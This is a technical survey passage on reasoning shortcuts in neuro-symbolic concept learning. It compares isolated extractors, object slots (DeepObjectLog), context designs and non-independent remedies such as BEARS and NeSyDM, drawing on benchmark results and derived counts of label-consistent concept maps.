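For the Kandinsky task, Andolfi and Giunchiglia used nine labelled objects, apparently one for each combination of shape and colour. They compared prototype networks with ordinary extractors that also process one object at a time. Some of these extractors used one network for both shape and colour, and others used a separate network for each. The pretrained versions first learned from the labelled objects and more than 150 altered copies of each. The table gives label accuracy, then concept F1 score, both out of 100 and averaged over ten runs.

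| Design | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, no concept labels | 50 / 26 | 50 / 22 | 50 / 32 |
| Separate networks, no concept labels | 50 / 25 | 50 / 20 | 50 / 22 |
| One network, pretrained on labelled objects | 51 / 58 | 51 / 57 | 51 / 56 |
| Separate networks, pretrained on labelled objects | 81 / 91 | 77 / 90 | 76 / 90 |
| Prototype networks | 99 / 94 | 88 / 92 | 79 / 90 |

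On this task, separate networks outperformed a single one only when concept labels were available. With the labelled objects, separate networks reached concept scores of 90 or 91, compared with 56 to 58 for the single network. Prototypes added at most 3 points to the concept score. They raised the label score more, especially for DeepProbLog, where it rose from 81 to 99.

The models in the first two rows never learned the task, since a label accuracy of 50 on a yes-or-no question is what guessing would achieve. Their results show that isolation and separate networks weren't enough for successful training in this set-up, but they don't demonstrate reasoning shortcuts. Only the count shows that wrong concepts would remain even if training had succeeded.

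MNIST-EvenOdd shows more clearly what prototypes add, since a digit has only one attribute to predict. With one labelled image per digit, prototype networks scored between 95 and 98 on the concepts. Ordinary extractors pretrained on altered copies of the same images scored 55 with DeepProbLog, 42 with the semantic loss and 39 with Logic Tensor Networks. Later training on sums can undo the benefit of pretraining. Returning to the labelled images before every epoch raised the score to 94 with the semantic loss and 81 with DeepProbLog, but the score with Logic Tensor Networks was only 19. Part of the prototype networks' advantage may also come from their convolutional design, which differed from that of the ordinary extractors.

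Results were worse when some values had no labelled example. On the Kandinsky task, leaving out one value reduced the concept score from 90–94 to 64–73, and leaving out two reduced it to 41–55. If the embeddings had formed one cluster per value, the model could have identified a single missing shape or colour by elimination, and the score wouldn't have fallen (derived). The trained networks evidently didn't meet the theorem's assumption in these cases.

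The method helped much less on the real driving scenes of BDD-OIA. With 126 annotated images and one prototype network for each of the 21 concepts, the concept score rose from 8 to 16, with a standard deviation of 15, while accuracy on the actions fell from 77% to 63%. Some concepts are rare in this data set, and the annotations contain errors. All 21 networks also receive the same summary of the whole frame, so the network for pedestrians has access to information about the traffic lights.

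## Scenes in which the objects must first be found

In BDD-OIA, the driving data set from the first section, a model receives one photograph per scene and predicts 21 binary concepts and four actions: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. If one crop showed the pedestrian and another the traffic light, a factorized extractor would leave one map for the stopping rule, the intended one, instead of 27. But the data set has no such crops, so a network that predicts "pedestrian" receives the same picture as one that predicts "red light".

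In the full task, the rule for turning left uses six concepts. Three allow the turn, such as a green light for the left lane, and three forbid it, such as an obstacle on the left. The car may turn if at least one of the first three is present and none of the last three are, which is true for 7 of the 64 combinations. An extractor that predicts the six concepts together has 7⁷ × 57⁵⁷, or about 10¹⁰⁶, label-consistent maps (derived). For moving forward and stopping, Marconato and colleagues count 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰, or about 10⁶⁹¹. With a separate crop for each concept and all 64 combinations in the data, only the identity would fit the left-turn labels (derived).

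In the 2023 experiments, DeepProbLog scored 39.4 on concepts when trained on actions alone, 48.1 with the entropy term added, and 60.5 with concept labels instead of the entropy term. Marconato and colleagues also trained an extractor on the concept annotations alone and then froze it. It scored 60.3, so about 60 seems to be the limit for this network and these annotations. For some actions, the model trained without concept labels predicted the same concepts whatever the true ones were. Concept labels prevented this except for left turns, where annotators had marked the necessary concepts as absent in many scenes.

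These results don't show what isolation would achieve on real scenes. The paper describes all its models from MNIST-EvenOdd onwards as disentangled by construction, but according to its appendix, the BDD-OIA model predicts the concepts together.

Newer results are no more encouraging. Andolfi and Giunchiglia report a baseline score of 8, which is too low to be comparable with the 2023 results. They also gave DeepProbLog a separate network for each concept and trained it on their annotated frames. Its concept score fell sharply as they added more frames without concept labels.

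*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) uses a smaller version with six concepts and a single stop-or-go label. The paper notes that this label barely constrains the concepts. Its stopping rule matches only 97.1% of the released labels, so the remaining frames violate the assumption that the rule is correct.

### Boxes from a pretrained detector

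A developer can obtain crops by running an object detector first. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for photographs. A pretrained detector proposes boxes, and a filter removes those that are too small, too large or too uncertain. If two boxes overlap strongly, the filter keeps only the more certain one. A second pretrained model, based on the image-and-text model CLIP, then describes each crop and the whole image by a list of concepts. The system combines these lists, for example by adding them up, and a linear layer, the only part that training changes, predicts the label.

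The system needs no new annotations, but its detector was already trained on many. Mask R-CNN, one of the two detectors used, was trained on the object annotations of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The other, Segment Anything, is a general-purpose model that can outline arbitrary objects. Steinmann and colleagues tested both on COCOLogic, which sorts COCO photographs into ten classes using logical rules about the objects in them. The rules can require or exclude certain objects and can depend on how many there are.

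A model that used only whole-image concepts scored 58.8, or 60.0 when allowed as many concepts as the object-based system. Segment Anything raised the score to 62.4 and Mask R-CNN to 68.8. Most of the gain therefore required a detector trained on the same kind of annotations that determine the labels. Similarly, a detector that recognizes pedestrians would supply one of the driving concepts, leaving the extractor to learn only the colour of the traffic light.

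Steinmann and colleagues measured task performance and judged the concepts only by examples. They write that object-level concepts allow closer inspection but don't remove the shortcut problem. Their system also doesn't enforce isolation, since it predicts from the concepts of the whole image as well as those of the crops.

If the detector misses an object, there is no crop of it, and the rule treats the object as absent. Suppose that 5% of the frames with a green light and no detected pedestrian are labelled "stop" because the detector missed someone. The network receives only the crop of the light, so the loss is lowest if it gives every green light a 5% probability of being red (derived). The harm is small if the misses are rare and random. But if they occur mostly at night, and the crop shows that it is dark, the network will learn to misread green lights at night.

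If a box contains both a pedestrian and a traffic light, the objects are no longer isolated, and the pedestrian network can again respond to the light. Removing overlapping boxes can delete one of two people standing close together, which matters for any rule that depends on a count. On COCOLogic, accuracy declined when the system used more than three objects per image, which Steinmann and colleagues attribute to faulty or redundant detections.

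### How slots compete for pixels

The alternative is to learn the division into objects together with the task. Most systems that do this use slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020). A slot is a vector in which the network stores one object. The method works as follows:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, which also contain their position in the image.
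2. The system draws starting values for N slots at random from one learned distribution.
3. It computes a similarity score m(i, j) between each grid cell i and each slot j, and converts the scores into weights:

   A(i, j) = exp(m(i, j)) / Σ over slots l of exp(m(i, l))

4. Each slot receives the average of all feature vectors, weighted by its own weights.
5. A single update network, the same for every slot, combines this average with the slot's previous value. The system then repeats steps 3 to 5 a few times.
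6. A decoder draws each slot separately, together with a mask that determines where the drawing is visible. Training reduces the difference between the combined drawing and the image.

The slots compete for cells in step 3. The weights of each cell add up to 1, so a slot can gain weight on a cell only if other slots lose it. With two slots and scores of 2 and 0, the first slot gets 88% of the cell's weight and the second gets 12%. After a few rounds, cells that belong to the same object usually end up with the same slot.

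If one classifier is then applied to every slot, the system shares its weights across objects, like the shared encoders of earlier sections. However, the slots isolate objects only approximately. No attention weight is exactly 0, so every slot receives a little of every cell, and the convolutional network has already mixed neighbouring cells before the slots compete for them. The slots also have no fixed order, which does not matter for a sum. But to decide whether the left digit is greater than the right one, the model would also have to predict each object's position.

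### DeepObjectLog

Colamonaco, Debot and Marra (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision*, connect slots to a logical rule. In their system, DeepObjectLog, one small network estimates the probability βᵢ that slot i contains an object, and another predicts the object's class. Both networks process every slot separately. A program in ProbLog, the probabilistic logic language on which DeepProbLog is based, computes the probability of the label:

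p(y | s, β) = Σ over o, c of p(y | o, c) × Π over i of p(oᵢ | βᵢ) × p(cᵢ | sᵢ, βᵢ)

Here s stands for the slots, oᵢ is 1 if slot i contains an object and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is that object's class. In digit addition, an empty slot counts as 0. Suppose there are two slots and the only digits are 0 and 1. The first slot contains an object with probability 0.9, and its class is 1 with probability 0.8. For the second slot, these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1. The slots contribute a 1 to the sum with probabilities 0.72 and 0.05 respectively, so the sum is 1 with probability 0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.05 = 0.698.

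Training maximizes the probability of the correct label and the quality of the reconstructed image, and penalizes large values in the encoder's output. The system multiplies each slot by βᵢ before passing it to the classifier and the decoder, so a slot that doesn't count as an object contributes little to the reconstructed image.

In the main experiment, each image contained up to three handwritten digits, and the only label was their sum. Colamonaco and colleagues trained on 75% of the digit combinations and tested on both those and the remaining 25%. They compared DeepObjectLog with several neural networks, some of which also used slots, and with a neuro-symbolic baseline that used the same logic. In this baseline, a single convolutional network processed the whole image and passed its output to a separate small network for each possible object. This design resembles the extractors with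 independent heads discussed earlier.

Colamonaco and colleagues did measure concept accuracy, counting an image as correct only if the model gets the presence and class right for every slot. The table gives percentages of images, and the last three rows each show DeepObjectLog with one part changed. MESH is a refined version of slot attention, which DeepObjectLog also uses.

| Model | Sum, familiar combinations | Sum, new combinations | Concepts, familiar | Concepts, new |
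|---|---|---|---|---|
| MESH with a neural classifier | 98.9 | 18.3 | – | – |
| MESH with a transformer | 95.2 | 52.3 | – | – |
| Neuro-symbolic baseline without slots | 90.7 | 35.8 | 55.4 | 23.8 |
| DeepObjectLog | 94.3 | 90.0 | 85.2 | 65.5 |
| – without reconstruction | 95.8 | 89.6 | 64.6 | 52.2 |
| – "no object" as an extra class | 93.5 | 64.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 |
| – with original slot attention | 76.9 | 71.7 | 30.7 | 5.7 |

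All the models except the version with original slot attention did well on familiar combinations. On new combinations, DeepObjectLog did much better than the neural networks and the baseline with the same logic. It also did better on scenes with more digits than those in training, reaching 69.7% with four digits and 44.1% with five, compared with 52.2% and 25.1% for the best neural network.

On new combinations, DeepObjectLog got 90.0% of the sums right but all the concepts right in only 65.5% of the images, so about a quarter of the images had a correct sum and at least one wrong concept. Some training images contained only one digit, so their label was that digit's value. Few realistic tasks provide such direct information about a single object.

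In PokerRules, each image shows up to four playing cards drawn from five ranks, and the label is the type of hand. DeepObjectLog identified the hand in 97.9% of the test images but all the cards in only 32.0%. Colamonaco and colleagues explain that the rules only compare ranks, so any consistent renaming of the five ranks fits the labels, which gives 5! = 120 possibilities. Labelling the cards in a random 1% of the training images raised concept accuracy to 99.6%. Renamed ranks are still useful for new rules that only compare ranks. Without further training, the model recognized three of a kind, a hand missing from the training data, in 72.2% of cases, compared with 0.5% for the neuro-symbolic baseline.

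In CLEVR-Addition, the model receives two rendered scenes, and its only label is the total number of objects in them. Its concept accuracy, which here means its accuracy at counting the objects in a single scene, was 96.3%. Since the same network processes both scenes, it can't overcount one scene and undercount the other by a fixed amount.

For COCOLogic, DeepObjectLog used slots from a pretrained model for real photographs. Colamonaco and colleagues describe its concept accuracy without object labels as non-trivial. Its task accuracy was about the same as that of a purely neural classifier on the same slots.

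The exact sum over objects and classes limits the number of slots. If each slot can hold one of ten digits or no object, three slots have 11³ = 1,331 combinations and ten have about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ (derived). With ten objects, training slowed to less than one step per second. Replacing the exact calculation with a neural approximation brought it back up to 4.3 steps per second.

### Ambiguities that return with learned objects

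Crops supplied by a developer fix the number of objects and their boundaries. A model that must learn both can also satisfy the labels by dividing the image incorrectly. Suppose an image shows a single 7 and the model has three slots, each of which can be empty or contain a digit from 0 to 9. Sixty-three outputs sum to 7, but only three are correct, with a 7 in one slot and the other two empty (derived).

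Outputs can be wrong because an object is split over two slots. One slot could take the horizontal stroke of a 7 and the other the long stroke, and the classifier could label them 3 and 4. Two objects can also end up in one slot, so that the classifier labels a 3 and a 4 together as a 7. Sharing weights doesn't prevent this, because a slot with two digits has a different vector from a slot with one, so the classifier can learn to label the pair as a 7 without mislabeling any single digit.

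A slot can also carry information about other objects. The slot for a 3 might contain enough about the neighbouring 4 for the classifier to output 7 for that slot and 0 for the other. When the digits are separate images, encoding each image in isolation prevents this. In a driving scene, the slot for a pedestrian could similarly include the colour of the traffic light.

Even when each object has its own slot, an empty slot and a 0 both add nothing to the sum. A model can read each of them as either "no object" or 0, so four maps fit the labels (derived). DeepObjectLog can resolve part of this ambiguity because it also reconstructs the image, which would be hard if it read a 0 as "no object". The ambiguity may explain why concept accuracy fell to 15.1% when "no object" was just another class.

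Without reconstruction, the model predicted familiar sums slightly better, but its concept accuracy fell from 85.2% to 64.6%. Reconstruction alone hardly improved the concepts of a shared encoder on MNIST-EvenOdd, where the model received the digits separately. In these scenes, it can also help the model find the digits.

The count can be correct even when the slots don't match the objects, for example if one slot contains two objects and another object is split across two slots. Colamonaco and colleagues therefore also counted the slots with noticeable attention on some part of the image. In CLEVR-Addition, this number differed from the number of objects by 1.3 on average, compared with 2.1 for MESH with a neural classifier. Some of these slots may have covered background that the model correctly classified as "no object", so the measure doesn't show how often objects were split or merged.

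### Labels for a small share of the images

A developer can label the objects in a few images instead of training through the rule. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe, 2026) trains slots to reconstruct all the images and, in some of them, to match annotations of each object's shape, colour, size, material and position. Slots have no order, so an algorithm first finds the best match between slots and annotated objects. Each slot has separate parts for the different attributes. After training, a separate system learns rules from the predicted concepts.

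Whole-image labels never influence the concepts in this design, so they can't cause reasoning shortcuts, but the concepts can still be inaccurate. The table shows accuracy on CLEVR, where 1% of the images is 700 labelled scenes. Presence means predicting whether a slot contains an object.

| Labelled images | Shape | Colour | Size | Material | Presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71.4 | 21.8 | 88.1 | 83.6 | 65.9 |
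| 25% | 84.1 | 82.1 | 97.5 | 93.9 | 84.8 |
| 100% | 93.1 | 91.4 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 93.8 |

CLEVR has two sizes and two materials but eight colours, so part of the gap at 1% arises because colour is harder to guess. The rule learner could find the rule "contains a yellow sphere" with 1% of the labels, but it needed more than 25% for a rule about a large blue sphere and a small yellow one. It failed to find "a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube" with 25% of the labels and succeeded with 75%. Rules that combine several concepts need more labels because an error in any one concept can make the example misleading.

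Tiwari and colleagues also tested different numbers of slots on photographs that each show one skin lesion. With 1% of the labels, the model diagnosed 67.7% of lesions correctly using two slots, 66.0% using five and 64.0% using ten. They attribute the decline to extra slots that divide the lesion into meaningless regions. The evidence for this is weak, because the differences are about as large as the variation between runs, and five slots did better than two with 75% of the labels. A single slot for the whole image had the lowest accuracy with 1% of the labels (49.5%) and the highest with 75% (90.0%).

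### When images alone determine the slots

Under certain conditions, a model trained only to reconstruct images must put one object in each slot. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues proved this in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (2023). They assume that continuous properties describe each object and that the image changes smoothly with these properties and determines them completely. The theorem has three further conditions:

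- Each pixel depends on at most one object.
- No object consists of two parts that vary independently of each other. Otherwise, the parts would be separate objects as far as the images are concerned.
- The model reconstructs the images perfectly without losing information, and its decoder also lets each pixel depend on at most one slot.

Each slot then contains everything about one object and nothing about the others, so no object is split across slots, and no slot merges objects or includes context. The slots can still come in any order, and each can encode its object in any invertible way. The theorem therefore doesn't determine which vectors mean "pedestrian".

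*Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer et al., 2023) later extended the guarantee to object combinations missing from training. The extended guarantee requires a decoder that draws each slot separately and adds up the results, and an encoder that correctly reverses this decoder on the new combinations too. *Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention* (Kori et al., 2024) instead obtains a guarantee by assuming that the slots follow a mixture of probability distributions.

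None of these theorems covers training through a logical rule, but the first can be combined with the earlier counts (derived). If each slot contains exactly one object and nothing else, a classifier shared by all slots is in the same position as a shared encoder with perfect crops, apart from the order. The labels then determine the digits 1 to 9 in the addition task and leave 120 renamings in PokerRules. Training on labels and reconstruction together preserves the theorem's guarantee if the correct solution is optimal for both, because every joint optimum must then reconstruct the images perfectly.

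Trained systems don't fully meet these conditions. DeepObjectLog's reconstructions are imperfect. Colamonaco and colleagues prove no guarantee for the system and list reasoning shortcuts among its limitations. Road scenes also violate the conditions. A pedestrian behind a van doesn't appear in the image, and when a wet road reflects a red light, the same pixels depend on both the light and the road.

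## What the restrictions cost in expressivity

Isolation removes wrong maps by withholding the other objects from the network, but it also prevents the encoder from learning correct concepts that depend on those objects. A crop of one box doesn't show whether it is the leftmost box or larger than its neighbour. A crop of a man's head and shoulders may not show whether a van hides his legs. If the software scales every crop to the same size, the network doesn't receive the object's own size either.

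Suppose two objects are each small, medium or large with equal probability, and the concept is "larger than the other object". An isolated encoder does best by answering "yes" for large objects and "no" for the rest. These answers are correct for every small object and for two thirds of the medium and large ones, or 78% overall, and more data can't raise that accuracy (derived).

A developer can often avoid this loss by having the encoder predict each object's size and the rule compare the sizes. The rule can likewise determine "leftmost" from the coordinates of the crops. The encoder still processes each object in isolation, so the set of maps it can learn doesn't grow, but the developer must be able to write the relation down exactly.

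### A glyph that only its neighbour can explain

Context can also determine what an object is. One person's 1 can look exactly like another person's 7. Suppose such a glyph is equally likely to be the first writer's 1 or the second writer's 7, and the 5 next to it is in a style that identifies the writer. The correct sum is then 6 or 12, depending on the writer.

An isolated encoder receives the same crop in both cases. If it gives the 1 a probability of q and the 7 a probability of 1 − q, and reads the 5 correctly, its average label loss is

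−½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at q = ½, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). An encoder that receives both digits can identify the writer and has no loss. If 2% of the sums contain such a glyph, the isolated system gets about 1% of all sums wrong (derived).

The missing context can also favour wrong concepts, because the crop of the 5 does reveal the writer. An isolated encoder could read the ambiguous glyph as a 3, the first writer's 5 as a 3 and the second writer's 5 as a 9. The sums would then be 6 and 12, as required, and the loss would be zero. Only other sums that contain a 5 can raise the loss of this solution (derived).

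### Symbols whose meaning depends on position

Sharing weights also prevents a symbol from meaning different things in different positions. On a licence plate, the same round mark may be a zero in one position and the letter O in another. Similarly, the digit 4 contributes 40 to 47 but 4 to 74. If the concepts are these contributions and the rule adds them, a shared encoder predicts the same total for 47 and 74, so it can't fit both labels.

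The developer can repair this by giving the encoder the position as an extra input. But the encoder can then learn a different map for each position, which allows the same compensating errors as separate networks. Suppose the training data contain every number from 10 to 99, and each concept can be any whole number from 0 to 99. The encoder can lower every first contribution by t and raise every second one by t. With t = 3, it reads 47 as 37 and 10 instead of 40 and 7. Every whole number t from 0 to 10 works, so 11 maps fit the labels (derived). For the parity of three bits, adding the position input raises the number of maps that fit the labels from one to four.

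A better repair for place value is to have the shared encoder read plain digits from 0 to 9 and the rule multiply the first by ten. Only the identity mapping then fits the labels (derived). The encoder needs position as an input only if the appearance is ambiguous, as with zero and the letter O.

### How much context readmits wrong maps

A developer can choose what context to give the network, between full isolation and the whole image. The table gives the number of maps that fit all 100 sums of two digits. Each row lists the context supplied in addition to the digit's own crop.

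| Context for each digit | Separate networks | Shared encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| A sample of the writer's hand from another page | 1 (derived) | 1 (derived) |
| The left digit's reading, for the right digit only | 1 (derived) | 1 (derived) |
| Whether the other digit is at least 5 | 36 (derived) | 6 (derived) |
| The other digit's crop | 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ | 2.3 × 10³⁶ (derived) |

The writing sample is harmless because it contains no information about the other digit's value. The encoder could learn a different map for each writer, but if every pair of digits occurs for every writer, each map must be the identity. The encoder can also use the sample to tell whether the ambiguous digit is a 1 or a 7, so in this case the developer can provide the context without introducing the shortcuts.

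A single bit about the neighbour's value is enough to reintroduce shortcuts. If the encoder for each digit also receives a bit indicating whether the other digit is at least 5, it can read a small digit one too high next to a large one, and a large digit one too low next to a small one. A 3 and a 7 then become a 4 and a 6. The shift can be any whole number from 0 to 5, which gives the six maps for a shared encoder.

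Passing the left reading to the right reader is safer, because the left reader still receives only the left digit. It must give every left digit a different reading, or two different sums would get the same prediction. The right reader then has to correct any error in the left reading, and for some right digits the corrected value would fall outside 0 to 9. But this result depends on the rule. For three-bit parity, reading the bits in order with access to the earlier readings allows eight maps, compared with four for separate networks (derived). The design also doesn't resolve the ambiguous glyph, because the right reader is told only that its neighbour is a 5 and gets no information about whose handwriting it is in.

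Another option is to let isolated readers predict the concepts and add a relational module, a second network that combines their outputs. The effect depends on what the module is allowed to do:

- If it may revise any concept after receiving all the readings, it can carry out any swap or code, and the full 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ maps return even though the first stage is isolated.
- If it may only choose between candidates that the isolated reader found plausible, such as 1 and 7, the remaining errors involve only ambiguous glyphs. It could still swap a 1 and a 7 when both are ambiguous, since the sum is 8 either way.
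- If it only predicts relations, such as "larger than", it can't change the object concepts. But a learned module can compensate for renamed readings, as a learned rule can. If it also receives the readers' internal vectors, it can ignore the readings, and the labels may then not constrain them at all.

All three consequences are derived from the counts and not from trained models.

### Uncertainty that independent outputs can't express

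Context doesn't resolve every ambiguity. Suppose both digits are the ambiguous glyph and come from the same writer, so the pair is either (1, 1), with sum 2, or (7, 7), with sum 14. The best prediction gives each sum a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2. A network with independent outputs can't make this prediction, even if it receives both images. If it gives 1 and 7 a probability of one half each for both digits, the impossible pairs (1, 7) and (7, 1) get one quarter each, which leaves one quarter for each possible sum. The loss rises to ln 4, or 1.39 nats (derived). The increase comes from conditional independence, which is a weaker restriction than factorization.

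The same problem arises when the images are clear but the labels don't determine what the concepts mean. In two-bit parity, the identity map and the map that flips both bits fit the labels equally well. For an image of a 1 and a 0, a model that represents this ambiguity should give (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of 0.5 each. Independent outputs of 0.5 give each of the four pairs a probability of 0.25, so half the probability goes to pairs with the wrong label. To fit the label, a model with independent outputs must put all its probability on one of the two maps.

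Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained such a model 20 times. Every run learned the labels, and 11 of them learned the flip. The paper also proves a general result about which mixtures of maps an independent extractor can represent:

1. Take a set of label-consistent maps and one true concept vector, and collect all the predictions that these maps give for it.
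2. With independent outputs, some concepts are certain and the others are uncertain. Every combination of the uncertain values then has some probability.
3. All these combinations must yield the correct label, so the certain concepts alone must already guarantee it.
4. The collected predictions must therefore be exactly the vectors that agree on the certain concepts, with every combination of the others.

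Parity never satisfies this condition for the identity and the flip, because changing one bit always changes the label. A rule that copies the first bit and ignores the second does satisfy it, because uncertainty about the second bit doesn't affect the label. Every possible weighting of the maps can be represented only if each true vector has at most two predictions, and these differ in only one concept.

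Van Krieken and colleagues regard rules that meet the condition as irrelevant in practice. That claim is too strong for small sets of maps. Under the driving rule, a network can assign probability 1 to a pedestrian and an intermediate probability to a red light, and "stop" is correct either way. But in this task independence rules out a mixture of "pedestrian only" and "red light only", which is the mixture that matters for the ambulance (derived).

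*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proves that common losses push networks that assume independence towards certainty. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2025) disputes that independence is to blame for this overconfidence and attributes it to improper use of neuro-symbolic methods. The 2025 paper by van Krieken and colleagues replies that the test problem in *Independence Is Not an Issue* had no shortcuts, so the model had nothing to be uncertain about.

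That problem shows the opposite risk. Its label is 0 if both digits are 1, and 1 otherwise. With a shared encoder, the identity is the only label-consistent map, while a network that receives both digits together has 27 (derived). Van Krieken and colleagues compared three extractors on both tasks. The first has independent outputs, the second receives the two images joined and outputs one probability for each of the four pairs, and the third predicts one digit and then the other. The "spread" loss rewards equal probabilities for all pairs with the correct label. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. All numbers are percentages.

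| Extractor and loss | Parity: concept accuracy | Parity: calibration error | Other task: concept accuracy | Other task: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, semantic loss | 45.0 | 55.0 | 99.9 | 0.2 |
| Joint, semantic loss | 53.6 | 45.0 | 69.3 | 29.7 |
| Joint, spread loss | 45.6 | 6.6 | 75.7 | 0.8 |
| One after the other, semantic loss | 45.0 | 55.0 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| One after the other, spread loss | 51.0 | 10.2 | 88.8 | 15.0 |

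Every model in the table got more than 99.7% of the labels right. On parity, no extractor could do better than chance on the concepts, but two had a much smaller calibration error. They needed the spread loss for this, since a more expressive network trained with the ordinary loss was still overconfident. With independent outputs, the spread loss reduced label accuracy on parity to 51%.

On the other task, concept accuracy fell from 99.9% to 69.3% when the network received both digits together. This comparison directly measures how context affects concept quality, but it covers only two binary digits, and the joint network also has a different output layer. The extractor that predicts one digit after the other avoided this drop when trained with the semantic loss but not with the spread loss. No combination in the table was best on both tasks.

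Neuro-symbolic systems don't have to treat concepts as independent. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, point out that a DeepProbLog program can express dependent concepts by giving them a shared cause. For parity, the shared cause could be an extra random choice between the identity and the flip. Van Krieken and colleagues agree but note that benchmarks with fixed programs don't include such additions.

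### Ensembles and diffusion models

*Moose* (2026), a paper on learning concepts with ontologies, names two remedies, BEARS and NeSyDM. BEARS, the ensemble method described earlier, averages the predictions of several independent extractors, and this average need not be independent. If one extractor has learned the identity and another the flip, their average gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of 0.5 each. Every extractor can be a shared encoder, so BEARS doesn't have to readmit any wrong maps.

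Marconato and colleagues train the members of the BEARS ensemble one at a time. Each new member's training objective rewards correct labels, distance from the average concept prediction so far, and uncertainty. On MNIST-Half, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's calibration error on the concepts from 69% to 37%. An ordinary ensemble, which doesn't reward disagreement about concepts, reduced it only to 64%. In theory, full coverage may require one member for each label-consistent map, but five to ten members were enough for these gains. Training time grows in proportion to the number of members.

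*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) presents NeSyDM, which begins with all concepts hidden. A network predicts each hidden concept independently, the system reveals some predictions, and the network predicts the rest with the revealed values as additional input. For an image of a 1 and a 0, the first step can give each bit a probability of one half. If the system then reveals the first bit as 1, the network can predict 0 for the second with certainty, and vice versa. Repeated runs produce (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often and never a pair with the wrong label. The final label is the most frequent one among the samples.

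The table compares the two remedies with ordinary DeepProbLog, using results reported by van Krieken and colleagues. Each member of the BEARS ensemble uses DeepProbLog. Values are on a scale up to 100. For the digit tasks, the NeSyDM column shows the version that rewards uncertainty only among concept vectors with the correct label.

| Measure | DeepProbLog | BEARS | NeSyDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half, concept accuracy | 42.8 | 43.3 | 71.2 |
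| MNIST-Half, calibration error | 69.4 | 36.8 | 4.6 |
| MNIST-Half, sums of new pairs | 5.8 | 6.3 | 28.3 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, concept accuracy | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20.3 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, calibration error | 81.0 | 28.8 | 2.6 |
| BDD-OIA, concept F1 score | 10.4 | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| BDD-OIA, calibration error | 38.9 | 16.0 | 18.9 |

The count of maps explains DeepProbLog's results on MNIST-Half almost exactly. The training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Every shortcut of a shared encoder classifies 0 and 1 correctly and misclassifies 2, 3 and 4. If all ordered training pairs are equally frequent, concept accuracy is 42.9%. Of the 18 new ordered pairs, only 1 + 1 gets the right sum, which is 5.6% (derived). By the same calculation, shortcuts leave 1 unaffected as well as 0, contrary to Marconato and colleagues' statement that only 0 is unaffected, so BEARS's high uncertainty about 1 is unnecessary.

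BEARS left concept accuracy on the digit tasks almost unchanged, as expected, since it is designed only to reveal uncertainty. NeSyDM also improved accuracy, but the identity and the shortcuts fit the labels equally well. The improvement must come from how the method selects or combines equally good solutions, so it may not carry over to other tasks (derived). On new pairs in MNIST-EvenOdd, NeSyDM got only 0.02% of the sums right. On the driving scenes, BEARS scored slightly higher on concepts and NeSyDM slightly higher on actions.

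Dropping the independence assumption doesn't have to reduce accuracy on large problems. In one test, models predicted the weight of each square on a 30 × 30 map, then had to find the lowest-weight path across it. NeSyDM found the right path in 97.4% of cases, versus 93.7% for the best alternative. But NeSyDM relies on sampling, needs careful balancing of its loss terms, and scales only if the rule compiles into an efficient form or the label splits into separate parts.

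### Fewer examples and more objects

Sharing an encoder should also reduce the number of examples needed, because the encoder applies what it learns about a 4 to every pair that contains one. The sample-size theorem gives a guarantee for the shared encoder, but it doesn't measure how many examples the restriction saves in practice. Marra and colleagues still call it a research hypothesis that explicit knowledge reduces the need for data.

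There is more evidence on new combinations and larger numbers of objects. DeepObjectLog, which processes each slot separately, identified the concepts in new digit combinations better than a whole-image network did. It also did better than purely neural models on sums with more digits than in training. Marra and colleagues also cite earlier work in which neuro-symbolic training helped models generalize from shorter to longer digit sequences. The results for longer inputs cover only the final answers, so they don't show whether the concepts were correct.

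In separate tasks, NeSyDM added two four-digit numbers with 92.5% accuracy and two fifteen-digit numbers with 77.3% accuracy. If every misread digit makes the sum wrong and errors are independent, both results correspond to about 99% accuracy per digit (derived). The longer sums therefore probably failed more often because they contain 30 digits instead of eight, not because the model read each digit less accurately. But van Krieken and colleagues report only the accuracy of the sums in this test.

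### Correct concepts don't guarantee compositional reasoning

If the rule is fixed, correct concepts are enough to label any new combination correctly, but not if the system must also learn how to reason with them. Shahid and Rothe tested this in *Grounding vs. Compositionality* (2026), using images of number puzzles such as Sudoku. They compared an ordinary Logic Tensor Network, which predicts the whole solution in one step, with an iterative version that revises its predictions for each cell over many steps. Both recognized about 95% of the digits used in training.

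On hard puzzles that required longer chains of deduction than those in training, the one-step model solved 4% and the iterative model 36%. On puzzles with new arithmetic constraints, the one-step model solved 22% and the iterative model 52%. When the clues were digits missing from training, neither model could label them, but the iterative model still solved 31 of 50 puzzles, while the one-step model solved 4. Shahid and Rothe explain that the iterative model's internal vectors still distinguished the unknown digits from one another, which is enough to check that no digit repeats.

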